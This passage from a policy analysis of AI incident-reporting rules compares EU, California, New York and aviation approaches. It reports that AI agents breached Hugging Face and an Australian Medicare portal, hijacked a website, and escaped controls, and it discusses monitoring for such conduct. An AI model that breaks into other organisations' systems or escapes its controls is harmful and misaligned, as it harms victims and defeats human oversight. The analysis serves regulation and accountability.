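A broad reading of the exemption would make the Act apply least when a model was most dangerous, because labs often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A very narrow reading could expose a university group to a regulator's questions about every failed experiment. The Commission could avoid both problems by reading the exemption to cover a test that stays inside the laboratory, but not its effects on outsiders. That would be reasonable, though the text doesn't clearly require it.

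The Commission didn't gain the power to impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the five-day deadline for reporting the breach had passed. OpenAI might argue that the Commission can't fine it for a report that was due in July. The Commission could avoid that problem by investigating any weaknesses in risk assessment or security that continued after August.

The Commission may have to take a position on these questions in the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it was preparing in early December.

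### Late notice in Australia

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

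A victim that doesn't learn of a break-in for three months can lose the chance to limit the damage. An organisation that knows can change its passwords, check what the intruder saw and look for anything left behind. Hugging Face could do this in July because its own staff had noticed the attack.

SB 53's reporting rules require developers to report incidents to the state, but not to notify the organisation that their model attacked. Under the Code, reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. A company could meet every deadline and still leave an Australian agency uninformed, so faster deadlines in the state laws wouldn't have solved the problem. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that lost the data to disclose the breach, but it can't disclose an intrusion that it hasn't noticed.

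### Why near misses count in aviation

In aviation, "serious incident" means almost the opposite of what it means in EU AI law. Annex 13 to the international civil aviation treaty defines it as an incident whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. A serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result". If two airliners pass within a few metres of each other and land safely, investigators treat this as a serious incident.

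Crashes are rare, so an industry that studied only crashes would learn slowly, and many people would die in the meantime. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes.

The comparison between aviation and AI needs some care. The Hugging Face breach was an actual break-in, and was a near miss only in relation to catastrophe. Also, when two aircraft nearly collide, investigators know what accident they are worried about, but it is much harder to say which catastrophe an escaped agent came close to causing, or how close it came.

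New York's legislature tried to write a near-miss rule in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. As the National Law Review explains, a "safety incident" included several events that could count if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights;
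- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The Hugging Face breach matches at least two of these descriptions. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach did not demonstrate a higher risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as harm on the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York later replaced this rule with California's definition.

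A rule based on what happened would be easier to apply. For example, it might require a lab to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system. An engineer could check in an afternoon whether that had happened, and the lab would not have to estimate how much closer it brought a catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena would prefer to base reporting on what an event reveals. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or expose failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without either. Developers would also report the theft of a model, even if it caused no harm.

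This approach suits a field where nobody can list every danger in advance, but "unexpected" is hard to use in a law because a lab with a pessimistic safety team could claim it had expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to refine the categories as they learn, and to stop collecting reports on well-understood problems. The best solution may be a short list of events that labs must always report, plus a broader category that regulators can adjust.

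### The danger of too many reports

The strongest practical objection to a near-miss rule is that it would produce too many reports. In the simulated coding tasks that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, a monitoring model flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks. If the same rate held in real use, a company handling a million tasks a day would have to report about 630 cases daily. Few of them would involve anything like a break-in at another company, and an official reading hundreds of reports about misused passwords could easily miss one that did.

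Writing to regulators can also take engineers' time away from an emergency. Arnold and Llerena accept that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need an urgent full report. They suggest a simple notice first, then details once the company has dealt with the problem. Companies could combine smaller events in periodic reports, with identifying details removed. The EU Code already lets a provider cover several similar serious incidents in one report.

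Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to monitoring, because a short notice is cheap, while watching every agent takes staff and computing power. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says new duties to monitor models could give established companies a "moat" against smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb such costs. Exempting companies below a revenue or computing-power threshold can reduce this problem, but a small company's model can still hack somebody.

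Companies may also stay silent because they fear being sued. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI told the attorney general's office about its own failures. Other labs may conclude they should keep fewer records or answer fewer questions. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots and controllers report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

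Similar protection for honest reports could work for AI, but it should not excuse recklessness. A lab that promptly reported an unexpected escape would deserve more leniency than one that had ignored warnings for weeks. Any protection should also leave victims free to recover their losses.

Labs can also report too little, even under a broad definition. California's deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a lab that barely monitors its agents may have very little to report. A reporting requirement works much better when labs are also required to monitor for incidents.

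### Changes that companies and legislators have proposed

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of agent hacks. On 21 August, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California for a monitoring requirement. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential data.

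This would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk. It would probably not cover the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications through a public form, because the model didn't bypass any security. It might also not cover an agent that hijacked a website without reaching confidential information, as Mission Local says OpenAI agents did to a German website in May.

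OpenAI's request focuses on monitoring, so legislators would still need to specify which discoveries a company must report, to whom and how quickly. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, which could help with agents that get around internal controls. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He also found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company acted during the debate over the bill.

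The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session. No amendment to the definition of a critical safety incident appears to have passed by early December. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to change with the threats, but the law's annual review doesn't cover the incident definition, so legislators would have to amend it separately.

The Office of Emergency Services can also designate federal rules or guidance that developers may follow in place of California's reporting requirements, if the federal standards are at least as strict. The federal guidance of October 2026 on "control incidents" covers escapes that harm nobody, so parts of it might qualify. But following it would be optional, and few companies would volunteer to report more events than the law requires.

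Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a broader AI bill before Congress, but that it had not passed by mid-November. In New York, the office that receives incident reports can make rules and must recommend any changes to the law in its annual reports, the first due in 2028. Unless legislators act sooner, New York and Illinois will start enforcing the same definition in January 2027. Labs will have 72 hours to report incidents that qualify, but they won't have to report another breach that California would consider below the threshold.
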